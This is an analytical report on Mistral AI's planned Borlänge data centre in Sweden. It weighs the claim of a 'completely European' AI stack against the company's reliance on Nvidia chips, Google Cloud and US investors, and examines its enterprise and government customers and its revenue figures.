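Cold weather helps too. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and removing it takes less energy in a cool climate, as *The Data Centers Have Arrived at the Edge of the Arctic Circle* (2026), a Wired article reprinted by Kritik Bakış, explains. But this advantage may be shrinking. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that water could cool the Rubin chips without being chilled first, according to Capacity's *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter launch Sweden AI data centre project*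 (2026). If the water can be fairly warm, a data centre in Spain might also run without chillers for much of the year.

Borlänge could offer a large supply of power soon, which many other places could not. Paper mills use a lot of electricity, and the one that used to stand on the site had left behind a strong grid connection. Elsewhere in Europe, developers may wait years for one. Capacity has reported that Amazon's cloud business warned of seven-year delays. EcoDataCenter bought its first land at Borlänge in 2024 and expects to open in 2027. Mensch did not give speed as his reason, but it probably mattered more than cheap electricity to a company that wanted newly released chips running within about a year.

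The Swedish site also had political appeal. Mensch told the conference that Europe should act as a single market in which companies and states buy European technology, an argument that is easier to make with a data centre in a second country. The Swedish government welcomed him. Ebba Busch, the deputy prime minister, said at the same event that Sweden's position on AI would not "change tomorrow in a new tweet", an apparent reference to President Trump.

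### From paper mill to data centre

People in Borlänge had hoped for a factory. The forestry company Stora Enso, which had run the Kvarnsveden paper mill, sold the site to the Swedish battery maker Northvolt and turned down higher bids to do so. Northvolt promised up to 1,000 jobs making battery materials, then cancelled the project in 2024.

Erik Nises, the leader of the council, feared that a data centre would take over the whole site. He told the battery trade magazine BEST, in *Swedes fear Northvolt site will become a data centre*, that this would be a waste and that a data centre would create few jobs. He called the site a "jewel in the crown" for Swedish industry, with a direct grid link, a railway and clean water. Borlänge had no other industrial land left.

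The municipality then took control of the sale through its property company, which bought the site from Northvolt. EcoDataCenter bought about 20 hectares for SEK 400 million. According to *EcoDataCenter Breaks Ground on Borlänge Facility* (Oladimeji, 2025), this was a third of the mill's 60 hectares, leaving most of the land for other businesses. The political majority on the council backed the agreement.

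Nises attended the ground-breaking ceremony in September 2025. In the announcement EcoDataCenter (2025) published that day, he said the municipality valued what the company was bringing and was glad construction could start so soon. He had some reason to be satisfied, since the council itself had chosen the buyer and the terms. But the same month EcoDataCenter agreed to buy about 20 hectares more for SEK 200 million. The purchase will bring its share of the old mill site to around two-thirds, which is close to what Nises had warned about.

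He was also right about jobs. The site should eventually employ 200 to 300 people, according to EconoTimes' *Sweden's Falun Data Center Reuses Computing Heat for District Heating*, relaying a Guardian report. That is at most 30 per cent of the jobs Northvolt promised, none of which it delivered. Construction also brings temporary work. In July 2026 Bravida and EcoDataCenter were aiming to recruit around 150 electricians, pipe fitters and other staff for the site that autumn.

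### Permits, power and progress by late 2026

EcoDataCenter needed an environmental permit before it could build. The land and environment court announced the company's application in Nacka tingsrätt's *Kungörelse* (2025). The application was for backup generators "with associated data centre", naming the generators first because they burn fuel. The court took comments until April 2025, and Baxtel reports that EcoDataCenter had its permit by the time it broke ground on 24 September.

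EcoDataCenter has since begun work on another permit application for Kvarnsveden. Sweden's weather agency, SMHI, responded to the consultation in April 2026 with its *Yttrande över Avgränsnings- och Sevesosamråd* (2026). It raised no objection but reminded the company to use the official flood maps when assessing the risk from the Dalälven, the river beside the site. The consultation also covered the Seveso rules, which apply to places that store large quantities of dangerous substances, in this case presumably generator fuel. Because the first halls were already under construction, the new permit is probably for later buildings and should not delay Mistral's.

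The local grid company, Borlänge Energi, is building two substations next to the halls. They will take power from an existing station at Kvarnsveden and reduce the voltage from 145 to 10 kilovolts. EcoDataCenter has also ordered work on a third building. Bravida won a SEK 650 million contract to install the building's electricity, cooling and piping by the first quarter of 2028 (Bravida, 2026). EcoDataCenter has not said who will rent the building.

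In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that the first phase at Borlänge should still open in 2027, as Mistral had promised. The schedule now looks tighter. When EcoDataCenter broke ground, it expected to finish the first data centre in early 2027, but Bravida does not expect to complete the electrical work in the two halls until the middle of the year. If these are the two buildings Mistral has leased, it needs both to reach 23 MW. It must also install and test several thousand GPUs, so the site is unlikely to run at full capacity before the second half of 2027.

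## The claim of "a completely European AI solution", layer by layer

The landlord at Borlänge is Swedish and the GPUs will be American, but public claims for the project on 11 February presented it as entirely European. AFP quoted Mistral in English as offering "a completely European AI solution". In their joint press release, Mistral and EcoDataCenter wrote that their partnership "aims to deliver a fully European AI stack". Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral brought Europe "models, software and compute that is fully independent from U.S. players", according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*.

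AFP's version is the most sweeping, because a single foreign part would make it false. Its wording is also the least certain, because AFP is a French agency and may have translated the phrase, possibly from a French version of the press release. If so, the translation dropped the important words "aims to".

The companies stated their own version of the claim as an ambition, so it could not be false in February. In the EcoDataCenter release, they described the stack as "designed, built and operated across the entire AI value chain", with data kept in Europe. Two paragraphs later, they named Nvidia as the GPU supplier. They disclosed this openly, so they presumably did not count chips as part of the value chain.

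Mensch's claim is narrower in one way, since it rules out only American suppliers, so a Taiwanese circuit board would not count against it. But he was describing what Mistral already offered. Independence is also harder to achieve than European origin, because a European company can own its servers and still need an American company to keep them running. A Reuters report by Landauro described a more modest aim of keeping Mistral's technology and all its cloud servers in Europe. A server in Sweden meets that aim even if all its parts come from outside Europe.

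Three months later, Mensch gave a very different answer under oath to a committee of France's lower house that was investigating digital dependence. He asked whether Europe could compete in AI without relying on non-European companies, and answered "obviously no" (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He added that Mistral could not yet offer a fully integrated service because it relies on partners for buildings, transformers and cooling.

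### Who supplies each layer

The table shows the position in February 2026 for both the planned data centre and the services Mistral was already selling. "Outside" means outside the EU.

| Layer | Main suppliers | What an outside supplier or government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Site and power | Local grid company (Sweden) | Very little |
| Building and operator | EcoDataCenter (Sweden) | Very little |
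| Chips | Nvidia (US); TSMC (Taiwan) manufactures them | Stop new deliveries, spare parts and updates |
| Servers and networking | Mistral has not named them; probably Nvidia (US) for much of the equipment | Stop new deliveries, spare parts and updates |
| Cloud software | Mistral (France) on its own machines; Google (US) for much of the online service | On Google's cloud, demand data or switch off the service |
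| Models | Mistral (France) | Very little once a customer has the weights |
| Distribution | Mistral and Outscale (France); Microsoft, Amazon, Google, IBM and Snowflake (US) | Demand data from the US sellers, or make them stop the service |
| Outside firms that process data | Google, Cloudflare and others (US) | Demand data or stop the service |
| Shareholders | Founders and Bpifrance (France); ASML (Netherlands); Nvidia and venture funds (mostly US) | Refuse new money |
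| Governing law | French law for European customers | Order Mistral's US subsidiary to hand over data it controls |

The claim is strongest for the site, the building and the models. EcoDataCenter has a Swedish owner, and the US government has no obvious way to make it cut off a French tenant, short of sanctioning Mistral itself. Sanctions could work because EcoDataCenter also rents space to the American company CoreWeave and would not want to lose that business, but imposing them on a leading French company would be an extraordinary step.

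Elsewhere, Mistral is willing to use landlords from outside Europe. In June 2026 it announced that the American company Digital Realty would host a 10 MW cluster for it near Paris (Režić, 2026, *Mistral AI širi AI infrastrukturu s Digital Realty*). This is less serious than using an American cloud, because a landlord does not handle the data.

### What the US could do about Nvidia's chips

American export law applies to Nvidia's GPUs even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because it can cover products made abroad with American technology. The US Commerce Department can require a licence for shipments to a particular country or company and then refuse to grant one.

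This power works mainly by blocking deliveries, so it has little effect on GPUs that Mistral has already paid for and installed in Sweden. The chips start without authorisation from Nvidia, and the basic software that controls them runs on the same machine. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switch. A bill introduced in the US Senate a few months earlier proposed requiring exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. Location checks would not let anyone turn the chips off, but they would be a step towards controlling chips after sale, so buyers of later generations may face more risk.

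Under a ban, an existing data centre would deteriorate slowly. Export law also covers software and technical help, so Nvidia might have to stop sending updates as well as spare parts, and security flaws in its software could go unfixed. If 5 per cent of the GPUs failed each year and Mistral could not replace them, the 7,200 that Borlänge might hold would fall to about 5,600 after five years. Mistral could probably keep serving customers for several years, but its machines would fall further behind its competitors'.

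In February 2026, however, Borlänge had no chips and its buildings were unfinished. A ban that spring would have left Mistral leasing two empty halls. The same problem applies to its later plans. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale committee that Mistral wanted 1 GW of computing capacity by 2029, more than 40 times what it has leased at Borlänge, and Nvidia has yet to deliver most of the chips this would require.

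The US has already come close to rationing chips within the EU. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. France, Sweden and eight other EU members were among the allies that could buy advanced AI chips without a cap. The remaining 17, including Poland and Greece, faced limits on how many they could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of it was due to take effect. The rule would probably not have stopped Mistral from building at Borlänge, but it could have made a similar site in Poland much harder to fill with chips.

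A complete ban on sales to Europe is unlikely. Nvidia would lose a large market, and European governments could respond by restricting exports from ASML, whose machines TSMC needs to make the chips. But the machines ASML has already installed would keep working for a while, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so the US could retaliate. Europe has some bargaining power, but using it would be a slow and costly way to get GPUs.

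Mistral could run short of hardware even without a government order. Mensch told the committee that chips, memory, motherboards and hard disks were all scarce. If Nvidia had to choose between Mistral and an American customer many times its size, it might well serve the larger one first. But Nvidia has reasons to look after Mistral. It owns shares in the company, and in May 2025 the two joined a venture with the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX to build an AI campus near Paris, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). Mensch described Mistral's role in the campus as very minor. The headline of Euronews' *IA : face aux États-Unis et à la Chine* (2026) describes France as going its own way in AI "with the help of Nvidia", and the same is true of Mistral.

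### Whether Europe has a substitute

Mistral could buy GPUs from AMD, which would help against Nvidia's prices and shortages, but AMD is also American, so Mistral would still be exposed to US export law. Chips from Huawei would replace dependence on the US with dependence on China, and the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them could break American export rules.

Several European companies design AI chips. VSORA in France and Axelera AI in the Netherlands focus on inference. SiPearl, also French, designs general-purpose processors for supercomputers, which do a different job from GPUs. None of them offered a replacement for the Nvidia systems Mistral uses to train its largest models. In June 2026, Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, still saw no European equivalent.

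A European chip design would not make the solution completely European. VSORA and SiPearl both rely on TSMC to make their chips. TSMC is building a factory in Dresden with three European partners, but it is meant for older types of chip. European designers also use American design software, which gives the US government another possible way to pressure them.

Inference is the most realistic place to start because it needs far fewer chips working together than training does. Engineers can adapt an open-weight model to different hardware, although this takes work. A good European inference chip might therefore keep Mistral's existing models running through a long ban, even if Mistral could not train their successors.

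Mistral has only a little more choice in the equipment around the GPUs. Nvidia designs Vera Rubin as a complete system in which Vera is the central processor and Rubin is the GPU, and it also makes the links between them. Nokia, a Finnish company, could supply the switches that connect the racks, but the most expensive equipment inside the racks would still be Nvidia's.

Software is less of a problem. Mensch told the committee that running most cloud services mostly requires knowing how to use open-source software. Americans wrote much of it, but Mistral can keep and change its copies, and no export ban can make them stop working. The main exception is Nvidia's software for its chips, which Mistral cannot easily maintain by itself.

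### Google's part in Mistral's online service

Mensch's claim of full independence from US companies was weakest for the service Mistral already ran. Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, a directory entry last checked in May 2026, lists Google Cloud as the main supplier of computing for Mistral's online models, with Ireland as the default location. The directory is a secondary source, and Google's share may have been falling because Mistral was adding its own machines at the time. But The Decoder noted in February that some of Mistral's services still ran on hyperscalers' servers.

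Mistral's dependence on Google is a more immediate risk than its dependence on Nvidia. If the US government ordered Nvidia to stop supplying Mistral, existing services would continue. If it gave the same order to Google, any service running on Google's machines could stop that day, and Mistral would have to find room for it elsewhere. Google also has to comply with American warrants for data it controls in Ireland. In February, a customer of the online service therefore had more reason to ask about the cloud than about the chips, which Mistral's critics tend to concentrate on.

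Other American companies handle smaller parts of the service. Europe Alternatives lists suppliers of email, error logs and website hosting, most of which should see little of what customers write. Cloudflare's role is more sensitive because it sits between the user and Mistral's chatbot and, according to the directory, ends the encrypted connection there. The data is therefore briefly readable on Cloudflare's machines, even if the company keeps no copy.

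Customers have limited control over these arrangements. Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), which took effect a month after the Borlänge announcement, gives Mistral general permission in advance to use subcontractors and to send personal data abroad with legal safeguards. Customers have ten days to object to a new subcontractor and can do so only on reasonable grounds relating to data protection law. If the two sides cannot agree, Mistral may end the contract. A bank would have no clear right to object just because it didn't want to depend on another American company.

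Mistral has since introduced its paid option for European inference, which allows some transfers to subcontractors outside Europe. The data involved may be minor, but the exception is hard to reconcile with a "completely European" service.

The best argument for the Borlänge data centre is that it could remove Google, the American company with the most direct power over Mistral's running service. If Mistral moves a customer's requests from Google's cloud to its own machines in Sweden, Google can no longer read the text or switch off the model. Mistral would still depend on Nvidia for future chips.

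### American sellers and French alternatives

Many customers buy Mistral's models through an American cloud and never use Mistral's own service. Mistral can hardly avoid these sellers, because refusing to sell through them would turn away customers who already keep their data there. Philippe Latombe, who chairs the parliamentary committee, said at another hearing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the Assemblée nationale.

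Customers who buy Mistral's models through Amazon or Microsoft may be difficult to move to Mistral's own service later. Raconteur's *Mistral bets big on European sovereign AI* argues that these companies build their tools, working methods and purchasing around those platforms. Switching would mean redoing some of that work. Each such customer brings Mistral revenue but also has another reason to stay with the American cloud.

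A customer that wants a European host can use Outscale, the cloud service of the French software company Dassault Systèmes. Mistral's business chatbot and its platform for building AI tools have been available there since November 2025, as Dassault Systèmes' *A New Era of Sovereign AI* (2025) announced. Whether a Mistral service can fairly be called "European" could therefore depend on which host the customer uses, even if the model is the same.

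### Shareholders and governing law

ASML is Mistral's largest shareholder. Europe Alternatives also lists Bpifrance, Nvidia and several venture funds, including the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale committee that venture funds held less than 30 per cent of the company. He said Mistral would have been delighted to take on European funds, "but there weren't any".

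These investors do not make Mistral an American company. A minority shareholder cannot ordinarily demand customers' data or turn off a data centre. France's SecNumCloud certificate, which sets strict rules for secure cloud services, allows shareholders based outside the EU to hold up to 24 per cent each and 39 per cent together. Mistral would probably have met those limits in February, depending on how much Nvidia and other non-EU investors held. French law also lets the government block foreign takeovers of companies in sensitive technologies.

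Foreign ownership matters more for where the profits go. Mensch acknowledged that part of the return on Mistral's success would go to the United States through the funds. A company that needs billions for chips also depends on its investors to keep funding it, which gives them influence even without a majority. Mensch said Mistral had refused takeover offers and intended to list its shares eventually.

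Mistral's standard terms put European customers under French law and the Paris courts, according to Europe Alternatives. Customers in the Americas come under Californian law and those in Asia under Singapore's. These terms govern contract disputes between Mistral and its customers, but they do not protect customers' data from a US warrant.

Mistral set up a Californian subsidiary in January 2024, and an American court could order the subsidiary to produce whatever it controls. According to the directory, Mistral's privacy policy names only the French parent as responsible for personal data, which should limit what the subsidiary holds. Mistral could reduce what a court can obtain through the subsidiary by making sure that staff in California cannot retrieve European customers' files.

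### Relabelled dependence or less of it

Mistral can easily be accused of putting a European label on a product that still depends on American companies. Raconteur sees a contradiction in selling through US clouds while urging Europeans to leave them, but attributes it to necessity rather than hypocrisy. In Journal du Net's *Souveraineté de l'IA* (2026), two researchers at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argue more broadly that the EU wrongly treats cloud and AI as separate markets, when it cannot have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. Mensch agrees that the two are connected, and told the committee that they were really the same thing.

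EPGE's *Le Paradoxe de la Souverainete Numerique* (2026) argues that any attempt to recover digital sovereignty first makes a country more dependent on the technology giants. Mistral fits this argument fairly well, because it has to buy more from Nvidia to reduce what it rents from Google. It is still better off, provided it has enough chips to keep operating while it looks for others.

Mistral's defenders reply that a country need not make everything at home. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) argues that sovereignty does not require a country to manufacture every transistor, only to keep enough capacity and alternatives to have a choice. Puel's *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026) likewise looks for a course between the illusion of total independence and acceptance of vassalage. This must be right as a general principle.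 Nvidia relies on TSMC, which relies on ASML, so if every part had to be domestic, the United States would have no sovereign AI either.

The division of revenue also supports the defenders' case. Mensch told the committee that 1 GW of computing costs about $10 billion a year and can bring in about $20 billion. On those figures, if a customer paid Mistral €100, €50 would cover costs and €50 would be left for research and other spending. Chips made up about two-thirds of the costs in the rough budget for Borlänge, so about €33 would go on chips and €17 on the building and electricity. If an American cloud company rented the same halls, Europe might receive only that €17. Mistral's smaller sites may earn less, and it would spend some of its €50 on more Nvidia chips, but Europe would still keep a good deal more than €17.

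However, control over models and data matters more than where the parts came from only if the parts are already installed or another supplier could provide them. Neither condition held for Borlänge's GPUs in February. La Clé Publique's own standard is having alternatives, and Europe had no alternative to American chips for training large models. The defenders are right about the location of the servers and the ownership of the models, but they have not said where the next generation of chips would come from.

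Mistral's public affairs director, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, gave the committee a useful test for a sovereign cloud, weeks before the EU proposed a legal test. She said that foreign entities must not control the company and that stored data must never come under American jurisdiction. Mistral passed the first part in February, but any customer data it stored on Google's cloud failed the second. Borlänge should come much closer to passing both, provided Mistral keeps American subcontractors and its Californian subsidiary away from the data.

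AFP's "completely European" was therefore wrong, and so was Mensch's "fully independent from U.S. players". The press release's "fully European AI stack" remains an aim that Borlänge will not achieve with Nvidia's chips. Mistral could defend the smaller claim that it makes European models customers can keep and is building a European-run data centre where they can use them on American hardware. In the interview where he claimed full independence, Mensch also said that Mistral brought Europe "leverage". That was more accurate, because a customer with a second supplier can bargain with the first even if both buy their chips from Nvidia.

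## The "over 100 major enterprise customers": who they are and what they want

A second supplier gives European companies leverage only if enough of them are willing to buy from it. In February 2026, the main evidence of that willingness was Mistral's customer count. According to PYMNTS, the Financial Times reported alongside its 11 February interview with Mensch that Mistral had more than 100 large corporate customers. The Decoder described them as "over 100 major enterprise customers". By September, Mistral was saying that it "supports 125+ global enterprises' mission-critical AI transformation".

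Both numbers must come from Mistral, because nobody else could count its contracts. If they are accurate, Mistral's customer count grew by up to a quarter in seven months. The new customers probably included Airbus and BMW, which both announced agreements with Mistral in May.

### Who is in the count

Mistral does not appear to have explained what it counts as a customer. The carmaker Stellantis, for example, ran pilots for a year before it agreed to a company-wide deployment, according to RCR Wireless' *Mistral targets industrial AI with Stellantis deal, ASML partnership*. Mistral could have started counting it during the pilots or only after that agreement. It is also unclear whether a company that uses a Mistral model only through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud counts.

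Mistral AI's *Bringing customers to the frontier*, a web page with 42 customer stories, is the closest thing to a public list. It includes large companies such as AXA, Orange and TotalEnergies, and small ones such as Pretto, a French mortgage broker. Nine entries are public bodies, three of them in Singapore, and one is a university. IBM and Snowflake are also listed, although they sell Mistral's models to others as well. BigDataCorp uses Mistral through Amazon's cloud, so a customer story does not prove that a company has left the hyperscalers.

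At least five of the 42 also own shares in Mistral: ASML, CMA CGM, BNP Paribas, Belfius and the government of Luxembourg. Shareholders gain when Mistral's sales rise, so their purchases are weaker evidence of what an ordinary buyer would choose. Owning these shares is not improper, and a company may well invest in a supplier because it likes the product.

### How a run rate works

Mensch also told the Financial Times that Mistral's annualised revenue run rate was above $400 million, up from $20 million a year before. PYMNTS explains that this is the previous month's sales multiplied by twelve, so Mistral had sold a little over $33 million in that month, not $400 million over a year.

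A run rate can mislead when sales are uneven. Suppose a company earns €10 million a month from subscriptions and in June also delivers one custom model for €20 million. Its June sales of €30 million give a run rate of €360 million, but it will earn only €140 million over the year. Mistral sells both subscriptions and custom projects, and Mensch's figure does not separate them. If a company's sales rise every month, however, the run rate understates what it will earn over the next twelve months.

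The twentyfold growth depends on a low starting point of $20 million. Sifted's *Mistral inks €100m deal with French shipping giant CMA CGM* (2025) put annual recurring revenue in 2024 higher, at €30 million. The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth*, relaying an earlier Financial Times report, says that sales had probably passed $100 million after tripling since early 2025, which implies a base of about $33 million. Companies define "recurring revenue" and "sales" loosely, so the lower and higher figures could both be right, but from the higher base Mistral grew about twelvefold, which is still extremely fast.

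Sources report two very different revenue targets for 2026, and the lower one is much easier to believe. The Decoder reported that Mistral wanted to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, which would require about $83 million in sales in December. If monthly sales rose steadily from $33 million in January, Mistral could meet that target with only about $700 million in revenue for the year. Gend's *Mistral AI targets €1B revenue in 2026*, citing remarks Mensch made at Davos in January, instead describes €1 billion of revenue in 2026. Mistral would then have to average about €83 million a month and, given its January sales, finish the year at an annual run rate of nearly $2 billion.

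In September Mistral announced a valuation of more than €21 billion but no new revenue figure, so February's run rate appears to be the latest it has given.

About 60 per cent of Mistral's revenue came from Europe, according to The Decoder. On a run rate of $400 million, that would be $240 million from Europe and $160 million from elsewhere. European fear of the US government cannot directly explain the revenue from outside Europe, though a government such as Singapore's may have similar worries.

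If 100 companies had supplied all of Mistral's revenue, they would have paid an average of $4 million a year each. The true average must be lower, since Mistral also sells to governments and individuals.

### CMA CGM

The French shipping group CMA CGM spends far more than that. In April 2025 it signed a five-year contract worth €100 million, or €20 million a year. That was about equal to Mistral's entire annual rate of sales at the start of 2025, by the Financial Times' figure. CMA CGM had been an investor since Mistral's first funding round in 2023.

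The contract pays for people as well as software. Sifted reported that six Mistral employees were working inside CMA CGM when the contract was signed. By May 2026 there were about twenty, in Marseille and at the headquarters of the group's media business (CMA CGM, *AI Now Summit*, 2026). If each costs Mistral €200,000 a year, the team accounts for €4 million of the €20 million.

Together they built MAIA, a platform that gives staff AI agents connected to the company's own documents and applications. CMA CGM began rolling it out on 1 June 2026 and intends it for nearly 80,000 employees. Customer service is an obvious use, because the group handles more than 54 million requests a year. An agent can look up a container to answer a tracking question and pass harder questions to a person.

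Maritime Professional's *CMA CGM to Use AI to Boost Productivity* (2025) reports that Mensch and CMA CGM's chief executive, Saadé, expected rapid productivity gains when they announced the contract. A year later CMA CGM reported more than 55 AI projects across the group, but that count does not measure productivity gains. The company did not say where MAIA runs. It also still uses American suppliers. Its staff widely use Microsoft Copilot, and it counts Google as a major AI partner.

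### ASML

ASML has published the clearest result of any of these customers. It began working with Mistral under the agreement that accompanied its investment in September 2025. ASML (2025) said the purpose was to "explore" the use of AI in its products, research and operations, so the work began with few fixed public commitments.

One task is finding faults. ASML's machines generate terabytes of data, and an engineer trying to repair one has to search error logs and service records for the cause. In early pilots with Mistral, AI identified certain errors more than 70 per cent faster than engineers and just as accurately, according to ASML (2026). Depending on what "faster" means, a ten-hour search would now take three hours or about six. Either would be valuable when a repair is holding up production at an expensive factory. But the result covers only certain errors in early pilots, and ASML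 owns a large part of Mistral.

ASML and Mistral are also working on correcting distortion in chip printing. ASML's machines project a pattern onto silicon, and at very small sizes the printed lines come out distorted. Engineers compensate by altering the pattern in advance so that it prints in the intended shape. ASML had used AI for this for over a decade, and the two companies are now trying to find better settings more quickly. In January 2026 ASML completed an early customer test of its first generative AI tool.

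ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, denied at the time of the investment that the company had chosen Mistral for being European. According to *The Mistral deal* (van Gerven, 2025), he told the Financial Times that greater European sovereignty was only an "additional benefit". Van Gerven was sceptical and argued that strengthening Europe's technological autonomy is itself good business in the current political climate. By August 2026 Fouquet was praising Mistral for building capacity that would let Europe run AI "on its own terms", a plan from which ASML, as a shareholder, stood to benefit.

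### HSBC, Airbus and BMW

HSBC, the London-based bank, is a better test because it is not among the investors Mistral listed in September. In late 2025 it agreed to a multi-year partnership that gives it access to Mistral's commercial models, including future ones. HSBC said it would host the models on its own internal systems. It planned to use them to analyse long lending documents, translate text and draft messages to clients. The bank published no measured savings alongside these plans.

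Mistral cannot revoke the Apache licence that covers some of its models, but HSBC's right to use a commercial model presumably depends on its contract, even though the weights are stored on the bank's own machines. HSBC also said that it continually assesses a wide range of models, so it has kept the option of buying from other suppliers.

Airbus (2026) announced its agreement with Mistral on 28 May. Airbus will buy licences for Mistral's full range of products and can run them on its own premises, in "trusted clouds" or "wherever it makes sense". It also gets access to Mistral's researchers and a say in what Mistral develops next. Airbus plans to automate technical documents, speed up the design of parts and perhaps run models aboard aircraft and spacecraft, where they could recognise objects without a connection to the ground. Some of this work had already begun, but Airbus described most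 of it as potential.

Airbus specifies highly secure on-premises systems for defence uses such as coding and investigating cyberattacks, but does not specify where its other systems must run. One customer's needs can therefore range from complete isolation to an ordinary cloud, depending on the task.

BMW wanted a crash-simulation model that it could not buy ready-made, so it is training one with Mistral on its own data. Its engineers run thousands of virtual crash tests a week and have accumulated over a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of results, according to Fischer in *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*. The model could, for instance, show where a car's structure absorbs energy or flag anomalies that deserve a closer look, according to BMW Group (2026). Engineers would then spend less time searching the results of each simulation. BMW has not reported any measured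 improvement, and it did not mention sovereignty or hosting when it announced the project.

### The French armed forces and other governments

Sovereignty is clearly a reason for the French armed forces to buy from Mistral. Their ministry awarded the company a framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January. The agreement lasts three years and its value is secret, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. A framework agreement usually sets the terms for later orders by public bodies, so it is weak evidence of how much they will spend.

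The armed forces and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service can use Mistral's framework agreement with France's armed forces ministry (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would adapt its models using defence data. According to Army Recognition, the most likely early uses are military office work, such as summarising intelligence notes, translating manuals and searching maintenance records. The ministry has a classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, and does not need a data centre in Sweden for such work.

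After Pope Leo warned against using AI in warfare, Mensch defended these sales to reporters in May 2026. He said Europe needed its own capabilities because its adversaries were already using the technology, according to RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026).

Mensch told French MPs the same month that the public sector supplies about 20 per cent of Mistral's revenue. At February's run rate, that would be about $80 million a year. The Luxembourg magazine Paperjam reports that around 10 per cent "of that" comes from French public contracts, which would be about $8 million. This seems low for a group of customers that includes the armed forces, the employment agency France Travail and the state's digital directorate, so Mensch may have meant 10 per cent of all revenue, or about $40 million.

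The Decoder also names Germany, Luxembourg, Greece and Estonia as government partners. Luxembourg has gone furthest of the four. It signed a partnership in June 2025 involving its prime minister and the ministries for defence, digitalisation and research, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. Mensch told the MPs that Mistral was already installing services in Luxembourg's central government. Luxembourg also became a shareholder in September 2026.

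Germany was closer to a prospect than a customer in February. Germany and France had announced in November 2025 that they intended to use Mistral and the German software company SAP in public administration. They expected binding agreements by mid-2026 and deployment between 2026 and 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*. The Decoder gives no details of the work in Greece or Estonia.

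### Do these customers want a data centre in Sweden?

Mistral's customers could all value sovereignty without needing the Borlänge data centre. Mistral AI wrote in August 2026 that most of them run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, which Mistral does not operate. Customers may want software that runs on their premises, data that stays in Europe, or computing capacity that Mistral operates, and these demands are easy to confuse.

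There is strong evidence that customers want on-premises software. HSBC and the French armed forces both chose to run Mistral's models on their own systems, and Airbus requires this for defence. TIME (2026) says the option appeals to companies and governments that do not want sensitive data to leave their premises. Mistral has organised its sales to suit this demand. Sacra's *Mistral Building Europe's Sovereign Stack* reports that the company concentrates on private installations and annual licences, rather than charging only by the amount of text its models process.

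There is less evidence that customers want their data kept in Europe. Mistral saw enough demand to offer a European address for its online service, but it introduced an American one at the same time and has not said how many customers use either. A customer who cared only about location would have no reason to prefer Mistral to Microsoft, which has data centres in Europe too.

That leaves capacity run by Mistral, which is what Borlänge will provide. In its August statement, Mistral said only that "some" customers want to add such capacity to their own. This could help them cope with surges in demand. Suppose an insurer owns enough GPUs to handle 1,000 requests a minute but receives 3,000 after a storm. If it bought enough machines for the worst day, two-thirds of them would stand idle on a normal one. It could instead send the extra requests to Mistral, if it was willing to let that data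 leave its premises. Training a custom model also takes many GPUs for a short time, so a company might rent them for that and then run the finished model on its own machines.

Four organisations endorsed Mistral's plan to pool such demand by having customers commit money now for capacity it will build later. ASML and CMA CGM are shareholders, and the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts co-owns Bpifrance, another shareholder. Amadeus, the Spanish travel technology company, was not on the list of investors Mistral published in September, so its support is more informative. Its chief executive, Luis Maroto, mentioned capacity, control over deployment and continuity of service, but did not say that the computers had to be in Europe. Olivier Sichel of Caisse des Dépôts effectively did when he called innovation without dependence on foreign actors "an imperative for Europe".

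Mensch expects much greater demand. He told the MPs that a permanent AI assistant costs about €10,000 per employee per year and uses roughly one kilowatt of GPU power. If CMA CGM gave one to each of the 80,000 employees due to get MAIA, the assistants would need 80 MW, more than three times Mistral's share of Borlänge. They would cost €800 million a year, forty times what CMA CGM pays under its contract. Mistral's existing customers could fill the site if they came to use AI as Mensch predicts, but their present contracts don't prove that they will.

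### Price and quality as rival motives

Even companies that want to host a model themselves may be trying to save money rather than acting out of fear of the United States. Self-hosting can be cheaper for a company with many requests because most of the cost is fixed. Suppose the machines and licence cost €1 million a year, and an online service charges 3 cents per request. Self-hosting would cost 10 cents per request at 10 million requests a year, but only 1 cent at 100 million. A bank or shipping group could easily be large enough to benefit. It is hard to establish whether any of them chose Mistral for this reason, because ASML, HSBC, CMA CGM, Airbus and BMW did not mention price when they announced their work with it.

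These customers talked more about quality and practical help. Saadé said CMA CGM chose Mistral for its "world-class technology" and its ability to develop tools with the group's teams. An older Mistral case study, *CMA CGM empowers its workforce with Mistral AI*, attributes the choice to the models' accuracy scores. BMW wanted Mistral's skill in training, and Airbus negotiated access to its researchers.

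Model capability cannot fully explain why these customers chose Mistral, since a customer that wanted only the most capable model would have bought an American one. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* (2026) judged that Mistral was clearly behind in the race to build large models but might have found a different market. In October, FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA, pas seulement dans les discours* (2026) found that early results for Mistral's newest model were still below those of the best American systems.

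But the most capable general model may not be the best one for a particular job. No American model comes trained on BMW's crash data, and few American companies would give HSBC the weights of their best model to run on its own machines. Mistral offers a model that is good enough, engineers to adapt it and permission to run it privately. This combination would appeal to many companies even if relations with Washington were excellent.

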